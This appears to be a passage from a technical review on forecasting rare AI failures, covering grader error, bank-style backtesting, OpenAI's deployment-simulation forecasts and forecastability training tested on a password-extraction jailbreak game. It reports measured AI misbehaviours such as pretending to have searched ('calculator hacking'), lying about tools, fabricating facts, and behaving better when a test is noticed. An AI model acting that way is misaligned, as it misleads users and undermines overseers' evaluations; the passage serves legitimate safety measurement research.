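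Calculating p exactly from the model's output probabilities removes sampling noise, but this works only when the behaviour is producing a specific piece of text. For broader behaviours, importance sampling of outputs can reduce the noise.

### Mistakes by the grader

Someone or something has to decide whether each output is a failure, and for large evaluations this is usually another language model. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it marks as failures, and its specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it marks as acceptable. If the true failure rate is q, then

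measured rate = sensitivity × q + (1 − specificity) × (1 − q).

Suppose the true failure rate, q, is one in 100,000, and the grader catches every failure but wrongly marks one acceptable output in 1,000 as a failure. The measured rate is then about 101 in 100,000, roughly 100 times too high. Missed failures lower the measured rate, and they matter more when failures are common. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the point where the two effects balance. A grader that misses 20% of failures and has the same false-positive rate overestimates q when q is below about 0.5% and underestimates it when q is higher.

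False positives also distort repeated tries. An input with p = 0 appears to have p = 0.1%, so it has a 63% chance of at least one apparent failure in 1,000 tries. Worse, a grader may misjudge the same kind of output every time. For example, it might mark any mention of a toxic chemical as a failure, including safety advice. Such harmless inputs would then have the highest scores, and the tail line would reflect the grader's mistakes.

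The standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, solves the equation above for q:

q = (measured rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes how to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity by comparing its grades with human labels on a separate set of outputs. In the example, the formula returns the true rate of one in 100,000 if the developer knows that the specificity is exactly 99.9%. An estimate of 99.89% gives a negative rate, and an estimate of 99.91% gives a rate ten times too high.

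In the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use, uncertainty in the specificity contributes a standard error of about √(0.001/m₀) to the corrected rate, where m₀ is the number of acceptable outputs with human labels. Reducing this error to one in 100,000, the size of the rate itself, takes ten million labels. A developer who labeled that many ordinary outputs would find about 100 real failures and wouldn't need the grader.

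The correction also becomes unstable when its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is small. Even a large denominator doesn't make the correction reliable when failure rates are tiny. In the example, the denominator is 0.999, close to its maximum of 1, but the correction is still useless without millions of labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against reusing one set of error rates for several models, because a grader may judge one model's answers more accurately than another's. On biology questions, a shared correction ranked two models in the wrong order with high confidence.

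For rare failures, it is more practical to have people check every output the grader marks. In the example, the grader would mark about 1,010 of a million outputs, and reading those would separate the ten real failures from the false alarms. Failures the grader missed would still go uncounted, so the predicted rate would be too low. Measuring how much too low would mean searching for a handful of failures among nearly a million unmarked outputs.

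### What counts as a failure

Two people can agree on how to classify every output and still report very different risks if they define failure differently. Broadwater sampled 100 outputs for each of 90 prompts from a safety benchmark and had a language model sort them into categories. Two of the tested models, Gemma 3N E4B and gpt-oss-20b, scored nearly the same in a standard evaluation with three tries per prompt, at 0.978 and 0.989. The table gives the expected number of failures per 100,000 queries under three definitions of failure.

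| What counts as a failure | Gemma | gpt-oss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Harmful content, or no clear refusal | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Any of these, or gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

Gemma avoided a harmful request without explicitly refusing it in 14% of its outputs. gpt-oss rarely did so, but 6% of its outputs were gibberish. For a developer worried about dangerous instructions, the broadest definition of failure over-predicts the risk, by more than sixfold for gpt-oss. A narrow definition can miss partial help that a user could build on. Developers should choose a definition before they see the results, since otherwise they can pick the one that makes a model look best.

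These counts apply to queries like the benchmark's prompts, but ordinary traffic would contain far fewer harmful requests. They also depend heavily on how the grader distinguishes a safe answer from a failure to refuse. Broadwater reviewed 100 random outputs by hand and recommends a further audit focused on that distinction.

### Inputs that resemble one another

Broadwater's 9,000 outputs per model come from only 90 prompts, so they contain less information than 9,000 outputs from different prompts would. Two tries at the same input share its elicitation probability. *When More Sampling Hurts* shows that their covariance equals the variance of p across inputs, so the correlation between them is

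ρ = Var(p)/(q × (1 − q)).

With c tries at each prompt, the variance of the estimated failure rate is 1 + (c − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent outputs, where ρ is the correlation between outputs from the same prompt. If ρ were 0.3, the factor for 100 tries would be 30.7, and 9,000 outputs would give an estimate only as precise as one from about 293 independent outputs. If every prompt either always failed or never did, that number would fall to 90. The estimate is still right on average, but error bars that ignore the correlation are too narrow. Adding prompts would reduce the variance most, but forecasting the effect of repeated tries requires more tries per prompt, so a fixed budget forces a compromise.

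Different prompts can be related too. Suppose a developer writes 50 templates, makes 20 versions of each, and sees no failures in 1,000 tests. If all versions of a template behave alike, the 1,000 tests are equivalent to only 50, and the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 6% instead of 0.3%. The correct limit is usually somewhere between the two. Angell and colleagues found large differences between rewordings of the same request, so new versions do add some information.

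If all ten of the highest scores come from one template, they may be so close together that the tail line climbs too slowly and under-predicts the scores a new template could produce. Keeping only the highest score from each template avoids this, but the effective size of the evaluation is then the number of templates, so the forecast has to extend correspondingly further.

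## How forecasts are checked against what happened

A developer can correct a forecast for all of these errors and still not know how accurate it is. The most direct test is to compare past forecasts with what happened. Banks do this every trading day and call it backtesting, and their supervisors have worked out how much evidence it takes to identify an inaccurate forecasting model.

### The traffic-light test

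Many large banks use their own models to forecast a daily Value-at-Risk, a loss they should exceed on only one trading day in 100. The Basel Committee, an international group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets the rules for checking these forecasts. Under its current rules, set out in *Internal models approach*, supervisors count the days when losses exceeded the forecast over 250 trading days, about a year. Up to four such days put a model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone. The zone determines a multiplier on the bank's capital requirement, which is 1.5 in green, between 1.70 and 1.92 in amber, and 2 in red. In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model.

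If breaches are independent and each day has the same chance b of one, the probability of exactly x breaches in 250 days is

C(250, x) × b^x × (1 − b)^(250 − x),

where C(250, x) is the number of ways to choose x days out of 250. Adding this up for x from 0 to 4 gives the chance of a green result. For a correct model, with b = 1%, it is 89.2%, so the model leaves the green zone by bad luck 10.8% of the time. For a model with a true breach rate of 2%, twice what the bank states, the chance of a green result is still 43.9%.

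| True breach rate | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

Moving the boundary reduces one error but increases the other. If supervisors rejected models after seven breaches instead of five, they would reject 1.4% of correct models but accept 76.4% of those with a true rate of 2%. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives this as the reason for using three zones instead of a single cutoff. In the amber zone, the bank can present more evidence about its model before the supervisor acts. A longer record would help more, because with 1,000 days and a boundary chosen in the same way, a model with a true rate of 2% would stay in the green zone only about 10% of the time.

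The limits are looser for a single trading desk. A desk loses the right to use the bank's model if it has more than 12 breaches of the 99% bound or more than 30 of the 97.5% bound in a year. Both limits are 4.8 times the number of breaches a correct model would produce on average.

AI developers have far fewer chances to test their forecasting methods than banks do. A bank makes a new forecast every day, while a developer makes one for each behaviour at each release. Checking one bound against millions of deployment inputs would show very precisely whether that bound was right, but it would be only one test of the method that produced it.

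### Too many breaches, or breaches that cluster

Statisticians have more formal versions of the breach count. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a test that compares how well two breach rates explain the record: the stated rate b, and the observed rate b̂ = x/T, where x is the number of breaches in T days. The test statistic is

2 × [x × log(b̂/b) + (T − x) × log((1 − b̂)/(1 − b))].

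If the stated rate is right and T is large, the test statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. For a 99% bound over 250 days, the statistic is 2.0 for five breaches, 3.6 for six and 5.5 for seven. The test therefore rejects a model with seven breaches but not one with six, and it rejects a model whose true breach rate is 2% only about a quarter of the time.

The test also rejects a model with no breaches, for which the statistic is 5.0. A correct model has an 8.1% chance of a year without breaches, so the actual false alarm rate is 9.5% instead of 5%, and in most false alarms the bank is wrongly judged too cautious. A developer who worries mainly about under-prediction would do better with a test that rejects a model only for too many breaches.

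Neither count depends on when the breaches happen. A bank with four breaches in a year is in the green zone even if all four fell in one week, which could have ruined it. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objected that most earlier work checked only the overall rate. His test estimates the probability of a breach after a day with a breach and after a day without one, and checks whether the two differ by more than chance would explain.

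If the four breaches fall on consecutive days, three of the four days after a breach also have breaches, compared with one of the 245 days after a quiet day. The test statistic is 23.5, far above the same threshold of 3.84, so the test rejects the model. But if the four breaches fall on alternate days, no breach directly follows another, and the statistic is only 0.1, so the test does not detect the clustering. Later tests can detect such patterns because they use the number of days between breaches, which should average 100 for a 99% bound.

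AI model failures probably cluster too. When a working jailbreak spreads online, many people try it within days. A forecast could match the breach rate over a year and still be far too low for the week when the jailbreak is popular.

### Why average losses are harder to check

A breach count doesn't measure how large the losses were. Expected shortfall is the average loss on the days when losses exceed the Value-at-Risk, so it reflects their size. The Basel Committee now has banks base their capital on expected shortfall, but the backtest still uses Value-at-Risk.

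Forecasts of expected shortfall, such as a portfolio's average loss on its worst 10% of days, can't be ranked by score. Many quantities have a scoring rule that gives the correct forecast the best score on average. Squared error does this for a mean, but Gneiting proved in 2011 that no such rule exists for expected shortfall.

1. Portfolio A loses 10 every day, so its expected shortfall is 10.
2. Portfolio B loses 20 on 5% of days and nothing on the others. Half of its worst 10% of days have a loss of 20 and half have none, so its expected shortfall is also 10.
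3. Suppose a coin toss decides each day which portfolio a bank holds. It then loses 20 on 2.5% of days and 10 on 50% of days. The worst 10% consist of all the days with a loss of 20 and some with a loss of 10, so the expected shortfall is 12.5.
4. If a scoring rule made 10 the best forecast for both A and B, it would also make 10 the best forecast for the mixture, because the average score for the mixture is the average of the other two. The correct forecast for the mixture is 12.5, so no such rule can exist.

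Acerbi and Székely replied in 2014 that a scoring rule is needed to rank forecasts but not to test one. In one of their tests, the bank divides the loss on each breach day by the expected shortfall it had forecast for that day, adds up these ratios, and divides the total by the number of breaches it expected. The result should be 1 on average. A higher value means the breaches were too frequent, too large or both. The bank has to simulate losses from its own forecasts to find out how far above 1 the result could be by chance, so it must record the whole forecast tail, not just one number.

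Fissler and Ziegel showed in 2016 that scoring rules do exist for Value-at-Risk and expected shortfall together. The example above does not rule this out, because portfolios A and B have different Values-at-Risk (10 and 0).

Even a valid test has little data to work with. Losses should exceed a 97.5% bound on about six days in 250, and a single crash can largely determine the average of those six losses. A developer who forecasts the average damage from the worst AI failures would have the same difficulty, probably with even fewer cases.

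### Replaying conversations before a release

Williams and colleagues backtested OpenAI's forecasts for the Thinking versions of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. For each model, they followed four steps.

1. Sample real conversations with an earlier model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Have another language model mark each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies marked is the forecast.
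4. After the release, have the same grader mark real replies by the new model, and compare the two rates.

Eleven of the behaviours were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were kinds of misalignment, such as inventing a tool's results. One forecast per behaviour for each of three models made 60 forecasts. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. They recorded those for GPT-5.4 before its release. Afterwards, they improved their simulation and recorded new ones, still without having seen the outcomes.

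According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast was about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

These figures show how closely the forecasts matched the grader's later measurements, which may differ from the true rates. If the grader wrongly marks 50 harmless replies in every 100,000 as failures, a tenfold rise in real failures from 1 to 10 looks like a rise from 51 to 60, and a forecast that missed that rise entirely would still seem accurate.

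The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's existing evaluation on challenging prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the kinds of disallowed content. Within these nine, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts seven (54%). The simulation was right in all five cases where only one method was, although in three of these the challenging prompts had produced no failures from either model and so gave no prediction. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of about 84% of changes this large.

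The other method, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, was much harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It was more accurate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. However, a developer cannot tell before a release which rates will change that much.

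The table gives the five largest errors for GPT-5.4 and two of the successes, as rates per 100,000 replies. Calculator hacking means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
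| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Williams and colleagues mostly report errors without their direction, but the direction matters. Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 12 were too low, seven were too high and one was right, a split that could easily be luck. The sizes of the errors are more worrying. All five errors larger than a factor of two were under-predictions, while the worst over-prediction was off by a factor of only 1.5. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the forecasts were about a third too low, or about a fifth too low excluding calculator hacking.

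### Where the errors came from

Banks separate a bad model from a changed portfolio by calculating two results for each day. One is the actual profit or loss, and the other is what the bank would have made or lost if it had kept the previous day's positions. The Basel Committee has supervisors count breaches for both results and use the higher count.

Williams and colleagues similarly had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations, so the mix of prompts was right and any remaining error came from the simulation. They then compared the result with the replay of GPT-5.2's conversations to isolate the effect of the changed mix. The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause of the simulation error was a difference, since fixed, between the software they used to generate replies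 and the software that serves real users.

This is encouraging, since software is easier to fix than a change in what users ask. But the three releases came out within months of one another and served similar users, and the researchers warn that their results do not show that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do. They also found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between models, so forecasts based on the most recent conversations may be more accurate.

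The model also rarely took the replayed conversations for tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations. In its reasoning, the model mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from conventional alignment tests. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, the failure rates forecast from that test will be too low. Replaying conversations greatly reduces this risk.

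The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one real trial. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a later replay showed that the audit would have found it before release. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so the trial is weak evidence that the audit would find a rare behaviour.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues worry about a once-in-10-million catastrophe. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including such a failure, and if it appeared once, the estimated rate would be ten times too high.

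### Checks with public data and on coding agents

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 WildChat conversations that were two to three years old. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the measured rate. For six behaviours connected with tool use or long tasks, such as lying about tools, errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest, probably because WildChat contains mostly short chats.

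Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often a grader found anything misaligned in their replies to WildChat prompts. The ranking closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations, for the 11 models that appeared in both. Neither ranking was compared with what the models did in real use, so this agreement is not a backtest. They suggest that both methods may just be measuring the models' general quality.

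Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because an unreleased model with access to live systems could do damage during the test. OpenAI instead has another language model simulate the tools' responses. In a trial with about 120,000 coding tasks from its own employees, a judge model had to pick the real continuation of a task from a pair. With a basic simulator, the judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had access to the original conversation, the code and past tool responses, the error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

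OpenAI has begun to publish such forecasts when it releases a model. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated, for example, that a grader would mark about 0.056% of replies as possible harassment. OpenAI acknowledged that its estimates sometimes have significant biases, and it expected the real rates to be lower because the estimates left out the other safeguards that block harmful replies. Anyone who later checks these forecasts would have to count the blocked replies too, or the forecasts would seem too high. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the new model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result compares two models and does not forecast a rate in real use.

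Similar public checks by other companies are hard to find. Anthropic presented the tail-line forecast as a way to anticipate rare failures in deployment, but the published tests used held-out prompts instead of deployment records.

### Why held-back prompts are not enough

Jones and colleagues took their evaluation and deployment prompts from the same collection. When a researcher splits a collection at random, the two sides can differ only by chance. Such a test can reveal rank error, curvature error and kinds of input that the evaluation happened to miss, but not what happens when new users arrive, attackers adapt or the model gets a new tool.

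OpenAI's backtest, by contrast, covered a real change of model, users and season but involved hardly any extrapolation. The researchers forecast from about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 and checked the results against about 700,000 with GPT-5.4, so R was only about 3.5. All 20 behaviours were also common enough to count directly. The median error of 1.5 is therefore almost no evidence of how well a line through ten scores predicts the worst of a billion inputs.

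A developer with a year of logs could test both at once by splitting the data by date. The developer would draw 1,000 prompts from January, forecast the risk for a million prompts from February, measure the elicitation probabilities of those million, and repeat this for each month. The rarest inputs tested would be one in a million, which on a log scale is two-thirds of the way to one in a billion. Measuring a million probabilities is probably practical only if the developer can calculate them without sampling.

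Splitting by kind of prompt, as Schwarzer and Niekum did with families of attacks in their password experiment, is a harsher test.

### Designing a backtest for tail forecasts

The developer should record each forecast before the release, in a place where nobody can change it. The record should include the model version, the behaviour, the grader, the population of inputs, the deployment size and the forecast, along with any bound and how often outcomes are expected to exceed it.

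OpenAI's study shows why the timing matters. One of its planned tests was meant to check whether the simulation was more accurate than the challenging prompts. If the two were equally accurate, the chance of a result at least as favourable to the simulation would have been 13% with the forecasts recorded before the release and 0.6% with the revised forecasts. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected mistakes in the data, and the figure became 4.7%. They disclosed all of this and say the final result does not count as confirmation.

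The forecast must also concern something that the developer can observe. Deployment records usually contain only one answer to each prompt, so the developer has to run the logged prompts again and measure their elicitation probabilities to check a forecast of worst-query risk. The developer can check a forecast of the number of failures against ordinary records, as long as the grader is accurate enough.

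Developers often fix failures soon after users find them, which makes a correct forecast look too high. Banks deal with this kind of problem by calculating a second result with everything held fixed. A developer can do the same by running the original model, without the fixes, on prompts that arrived later.

Each error should be reported with its sign, because an average of absolute errors hides whether the forecasts are too high or too low. Results for short and long extrapolations should also be reported separately. Curvature error grows faster with R than rank error does, so a method could over-predict at R = 10, under-predict at R = 100,000 and look unbiased when the two are pooled.

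### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a method under-predicts more than half the time. If the forecasts are independent, 37 are enough to distinguish a method that under-predicts 50% of the time from one that under-predicts 70% of the time. The developer would conclude that the method is biased if at least 24 of the 37 forecasts are too low. An unbiased method would meet this threshold 4.9% of the time, and a method that under-predicts 70% of the time would meet it 81% of the time. Distinguishing 50% from 60% would take more than 150 forecasts.

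Even a perfect estimate of Q(n) is lower than the actual worst-query risk 63% of the time. If forecasts of worst-query risk are meant to estimate Q(n), the share that turn out too low should therefore be compared with 63% instead of 50%. Distinguishing a share of 63% from one of 70% takes about 300 forecasts.

Checking stated bounds takes even more data. If a developer gives a 99% bound for each of 20 behaviours, a correct method has an 82% chance that none of them fail. A method whose bounds fail five times as often as they should still has a 36% chance of no failures. Bounds estimated from small samples can realistically fail that often. Bounds at the 90% level would reveal a bad method sooner, although they give less information about the far tail.

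A developer that tracks many behaviours at each release accumulates forecasts quickly, but the forecasts' errors are correlated. A mistake in the simulation software or a new group of users can make many forecasts too low at once. If the correlation between under-predictions at the same release is 0.2, then 20 forecasts give only about as much information as four independent ones, because the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large as it would be if they were independent. The developer would need about 178 forecasts instead of 37, or nine releases instead of two. The developer can avoid guessing the correlation by treating each release as a single unit when calculating the error bars, but this requires a fair number of releases.

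The record will also leave out models that looked too dangerous to release, so the backtest will tend to show more under-prediction than the method would produce across all models. A developer can correct for this by also running the withheld models on later prompts, without showing their outputs to anyone outside the company.

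## Training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast

No forecasting method can make up for a rare kind of input that the evaluation lacks, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. For a given population of inputs and a given risk score, the shape of the tail depends only on the model, so further training (fine-tuning) can alter it. In what they call forecastability training, they leave the tail-line forecast of Jones and colleagues unchanged and fine-tune the model until the forecast accurately predicts the model's worst failures.

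### The training procedure

The developer needs many sets of inputs, each large enough to stand in for a deployment. In the experiment where a language model has to keep a password secret, each set has 935 prompts meant to extract one particular password. Training repeats six steps.

1. Split each set at random into a small part of m inputs, which serves as the evaluation set, and a large part of n inputs, which serves as the deployment. In the password experiment, m = 44 and n = 891.
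2. Fit a line to the ten highest scores in the small part.
3. Compare the line with the highest scores in the large part. The j-th highest of n scores is roughly the worst case among n/j inputs, so one split tests the forecast at several deployment sizes.
4. Calculate the loss, Σ w_j × (forecast_j − actual_j)², summed over every rank j that lies deeper in the tail than the small part reaches. With 44 and 891 prompts, these are the 19 highest scores.
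5. Add a regulariser, which is a penalty for changing the model's ordinary behaviour. For a language model, it is the KL divergence between the outputs of the trained and the original model. For an agent, it rewards a high average return on ordinary tasks.
6. Adjust the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

The weights w_j make each tenfold increase in deployment size count equally. In the password experiment, the highest score gets about 14% of the weight and the tenth-highest about 3%.

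Training needs a fresh split at every step. When Schwarzer and Niekum kept the same split throughout, training raised the scores of the prompts in the small part and left those in the large part alone. That made the forecast accurate for this one split but useless for new passwords. With fresh splits, every prompt is sometimes in the small part and sometimes in the large one, so raising the scores of particular prompts no longer works.

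The loss penalises over-prediction as much as under-prediction. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an earlier version of the work, describes over-prediction as the safer error. In the later version, the researchers prefer to forecast accurately and add any safety margin deliberately.

Training on sets of this size is practical because the loss depends only on the highest scores. The 19 highest scores in the large part must be among the 63 highest in the whole set, however the set is split. The researchers therefore rescored all 935 prompts only every fifth step, and rescored just the 296 that had scored highest at the other steps. A run on the smallest language model took 8 to 24 hours on one data-centre GPU.

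### Why training needs a constraint

A forecast can be accurate even if the risk is high. If the forecast is too low, training can fix it by lowering the worst deployment scores, but also by raising the evaluation scores. If the forecast is too high, training can fix it by making the worst deployment inputs worse. In an early version of the password experiment, with a fixed split and no safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. (Errors here are again in powers of ten.)

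Schwarzer and Niekum's main safeguard is an improving-only mask, which blocks any adjustment that works by raising an input's own risk score. When the forecast is too low, training can lower the deployment scores that are above the line. When the forecast is too high, training can flatten the line by lowering the highest evaluation scores, but it cannot raise the deployment scores to meet the line.

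| Password experiment | Squared error, before and after | Highest leak probability, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed split, no mask | 2.9 → 0.33 | 0.11 → 0.55 |
| Fixed split, mask | 2.9 → 6.4 | 0.10 → 3 in a trillion |
| Fresh splits, mask | 3.1 → 0.07 | 0.07 → about 10^−41 |

The mask made the model safer but the forecast worse when the split was fixed. The final recipe improved both safety and the forecast, but it also used four times as many training steps and rescored prompts more often, so we can't tell from the table how much the fresh splits contributed.

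The mask rarely blocks the corrections that matter most. In the password experiment, the riskiest prompts belong to a rare kind. When the large part contained such prompts and the top ten of the small part did not, the mask let training lower the riskiest one 98.3% of the time. When the top ten contained one, the mask let training do this 3.5% of the time, because the forecast was nearly always high enough already. The mask is still no guarantee, because all inputs share the model's parameters and lowering one score can raise another.

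### The password game and the gridworld

The main language-model experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. A system prompt gave the model a one-word password and told it never to reveal the word. The risk score was based on the probability that the first token of the reply would be the password. Most of the prompts came from four families of moderately effective jailbreaks. The remaining 0.32% ended in a string that an automated search had optimised to extract the password. About 87% of random evaluation sets contain none of these optimised prompts, while the deployment set almost always contains some, so the experiment has a missing-kind error by design. The researchers trained on 33 passwords and tested on seven others.

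In the gridworld, an agent has ten steps to cross an eight-by-eight grid and reach a goal. Most layouts have no traps, but about 0.15% are full of them. An evaluation of 96 layouts contains no trapped layouts 86% of the time, while a deployment of 1,920 contains about three on average.

Schwarzer and Niekum compared their method with two simpler ones. Direct risk minimisation lowers the risk scores of the same inputs regardless of the forecast, which in the gridworld means maximising the agent's return. Calibration uses past pairs of forecasts and outcomes to correct the forecast without changing the model. The table shows the factor by which each method reduced the squared error in forecasting the highest deployment score.

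| Method | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | below 6 | 6 |
| Direct risk minimisation | below 6 | 15 |
| Direct risk minimisation and calibration | below 6 | 26 |
| Forecastability training | about 60 | 14 |
| Forecastability training and calibration | about 75 | 52 |

In the password game, a typical error shrank from a factor of almost 60 to a factor of less than 2. In the gridworld, forecastability training did no better than maximising return until both were combined with calibration. Forecastability training did improve the agent more, raising the average return by 27% (against 18% for maximising return) and dividing the worst regret by 3.5 (against 2.6).

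The password result is less useful than it looks. Forecastability training and direct risk minimisation each lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, and no release decision depends on whether a probability is 10^−41 or 10^−39. A developer would have been equally safe with either model, but the one from forecastability training kept more of its ordinary ability. It answered at least 14 of 16 ordinary prompts normally in every run, compared with nine at most after direct risk minimisation.

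Both experiments used exact risk scores, which developers of real agents can rarely calculate. In a further gridworld test, the researchers estimated each score from sampled episodes. With one episode per layout, the squared error still fell 6.5-fold, but the agent's average return dropped from 0.76 to 0.16. With 16 episodes, the error fell about 30-fold and the return rose to 0.91. Training to maximise return instead, with the same sampling, cut the error about tenfold.

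### Changing the model as little as possible

Training can reduce the forecast error by bringing the highest scores closer together, even without making the tail straighter, because rank error shrinks with the slope of the tail. But this requires changing the model a great deal, and a developer who has already run other evaluations may not want a different model.

Minimal-change training replaces the mask with two other constraints. The first penalises any rise in a score above its original value, but lets a score that training has pushed below that value rise back to it. The second stops the squeezing by comparing the standard deviation of the highest scores with that of a straightened copy of the original tail, and penalising differences beyond a small margin.

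Schwarzer and Niekum tried this on a harder version of the password game, whose system prompt gives stricter instructions, and on toxic prompts from WildChat, for which the untrained forecast had been too low for all eleven models. Each toxic set had 250 evaluation prompts and 2,050 deployment prompts, and the line was fitted to the 50 highest scores instead of the top ten. The third column of the table checks the effect of squeezing by rescaling the trained scores to the spread of the straightened original tail before measuring the error. A value below 1 means the forecast would have become worse without the squeezing.

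| Prompts and constraint | Squared error divided by | With the spread restored | Highest probability divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password, mask | 185 | 0.20 | about 10^44 |
| Password, minimal change | 4.4 | 3.5 | about 400 |
| Toxic, mask | 6.4 | 0.18 | about 10^46 |
| Toxic, minimal change | 3.2 | 3.2 | about 50 |

By this check, the mask's large gains came from lowering and squeezing the tail, while the smaller gains from minimal-change training came mostly from straightening it. Schwarzer and Niekum treat the check as a diagnostic because its numbers depend on how the squeezing is undone.

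The results on toxic prompts are the best evidence so far that the idea works outside a constructed example. The forecast improved for 33 of the 40 held-out sets, and the trained models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. On one set with a large initial error, the typical forecast error fell from a factor of about 30 to about 4. However, in all 40 sets, the probability of an offensive first word rose for at least one prompt, in the worst case about tenfold.

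Straightening the tail alone could not have produced much larger gains with these evaluation sets. Even an exactly straight tail with the same spread would have divided the squared error by only 4.7 on the passwords and 6.2 on the toxic prompts, because rank error would remain. This limit depends mostly on how many scores are used to fit the line. For the toxic prompts, the researchers calculated a limit between 22 and 31 with 200 scores and 88 with 1,000, but using that many scores would require larger evaluation sets.

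### When training went wrong

The first attempt on toxic prompts broke the models. The regulariser was meant to preserve ordinary replies, but it acted on the first token the model generated, which in the default mode only opens a passage of private reasoning. The risk score came from the first token of a reply without reasoning, which nothing protected. After training, the models began their replies to all 256 ordinary test prompts with two asterisks. The researchers then sampled 16 full replies from each of three model sizes, and none was usable. Direct risk minimisation did the same damage.

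The forecast's squared error fell in all 12 of these runs, by factors between 2 and 560. A model that answers everything with asterisks almost never begins with an offensive word, so its worst case is easy to predict. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count the runs as evidence for their method. Using the mask to move the regulariser to the right token was not enough to keep the model intact. One run with the mask still gave degenerate replies to nine of 16 ordinary prompts, and it took minimal-change training to prevent such damage.

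The first run on a larger model, Qwen3-8B, reduced the squared error by a factor of only 1.44, partly because the untrained model leaked passwords so readily that there was little to extrapolate. For 16 of 21 combinations of run and password, at least one deployment prompt extracted the password at least 99% of the time. The training was also too short. Tripling the number of steps raised the factor to 6.1, and with a higher learning rate and fewer passwords per step it reached 34.

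In the harder version of the game, the average factor was at least 131 for all four model sizes from 0.6B to 8B, though individual runs ranged from 6 to 3,820. These averages overstate how well the method works. The worst prompt still nearly always succeeded against some of the untrained models, so a forecaster who guessed a probability of 1 every time would have done very well. For the 4B model, that guess has a squared error of 0.009, compared with 0.113 for the trained model's forecast. The factors there are large mostly because the line did so badly before training.

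Nobody has published a test of forecastability training on models above 8B parameters. All the language-model experiments also scored a single token, which is very different from scoring a harmful plan or sabotaged code.

### Correcting the forecast or lowering the risk

Calibration is much cheaper than retraining a model. The developer only has to fit a line that predicts past outcomes from past forecasts:

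corrected forecast = α × forecast + β.

If past forecasts were all too low by the same amount, β corrects for the shortfall, whatever its cause. In the password test where evaluation and deployment used different families of attacks, calibration reduced the squared error about twelvefold, from 13.8 to 1.2, because the same gap recurred for every password. Without that difference in attacks, calibration reduced the squared error only about fourfold.

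A calibrated forecast can be accurate and still give little information about the model being evaluated. In the gridworld test with sampled episodes, α was often close to zero, so the new evaluation hardly affected the corrected forecast. The forecast was nearly the same for every set of layouts, roughly the average of past worst cases.

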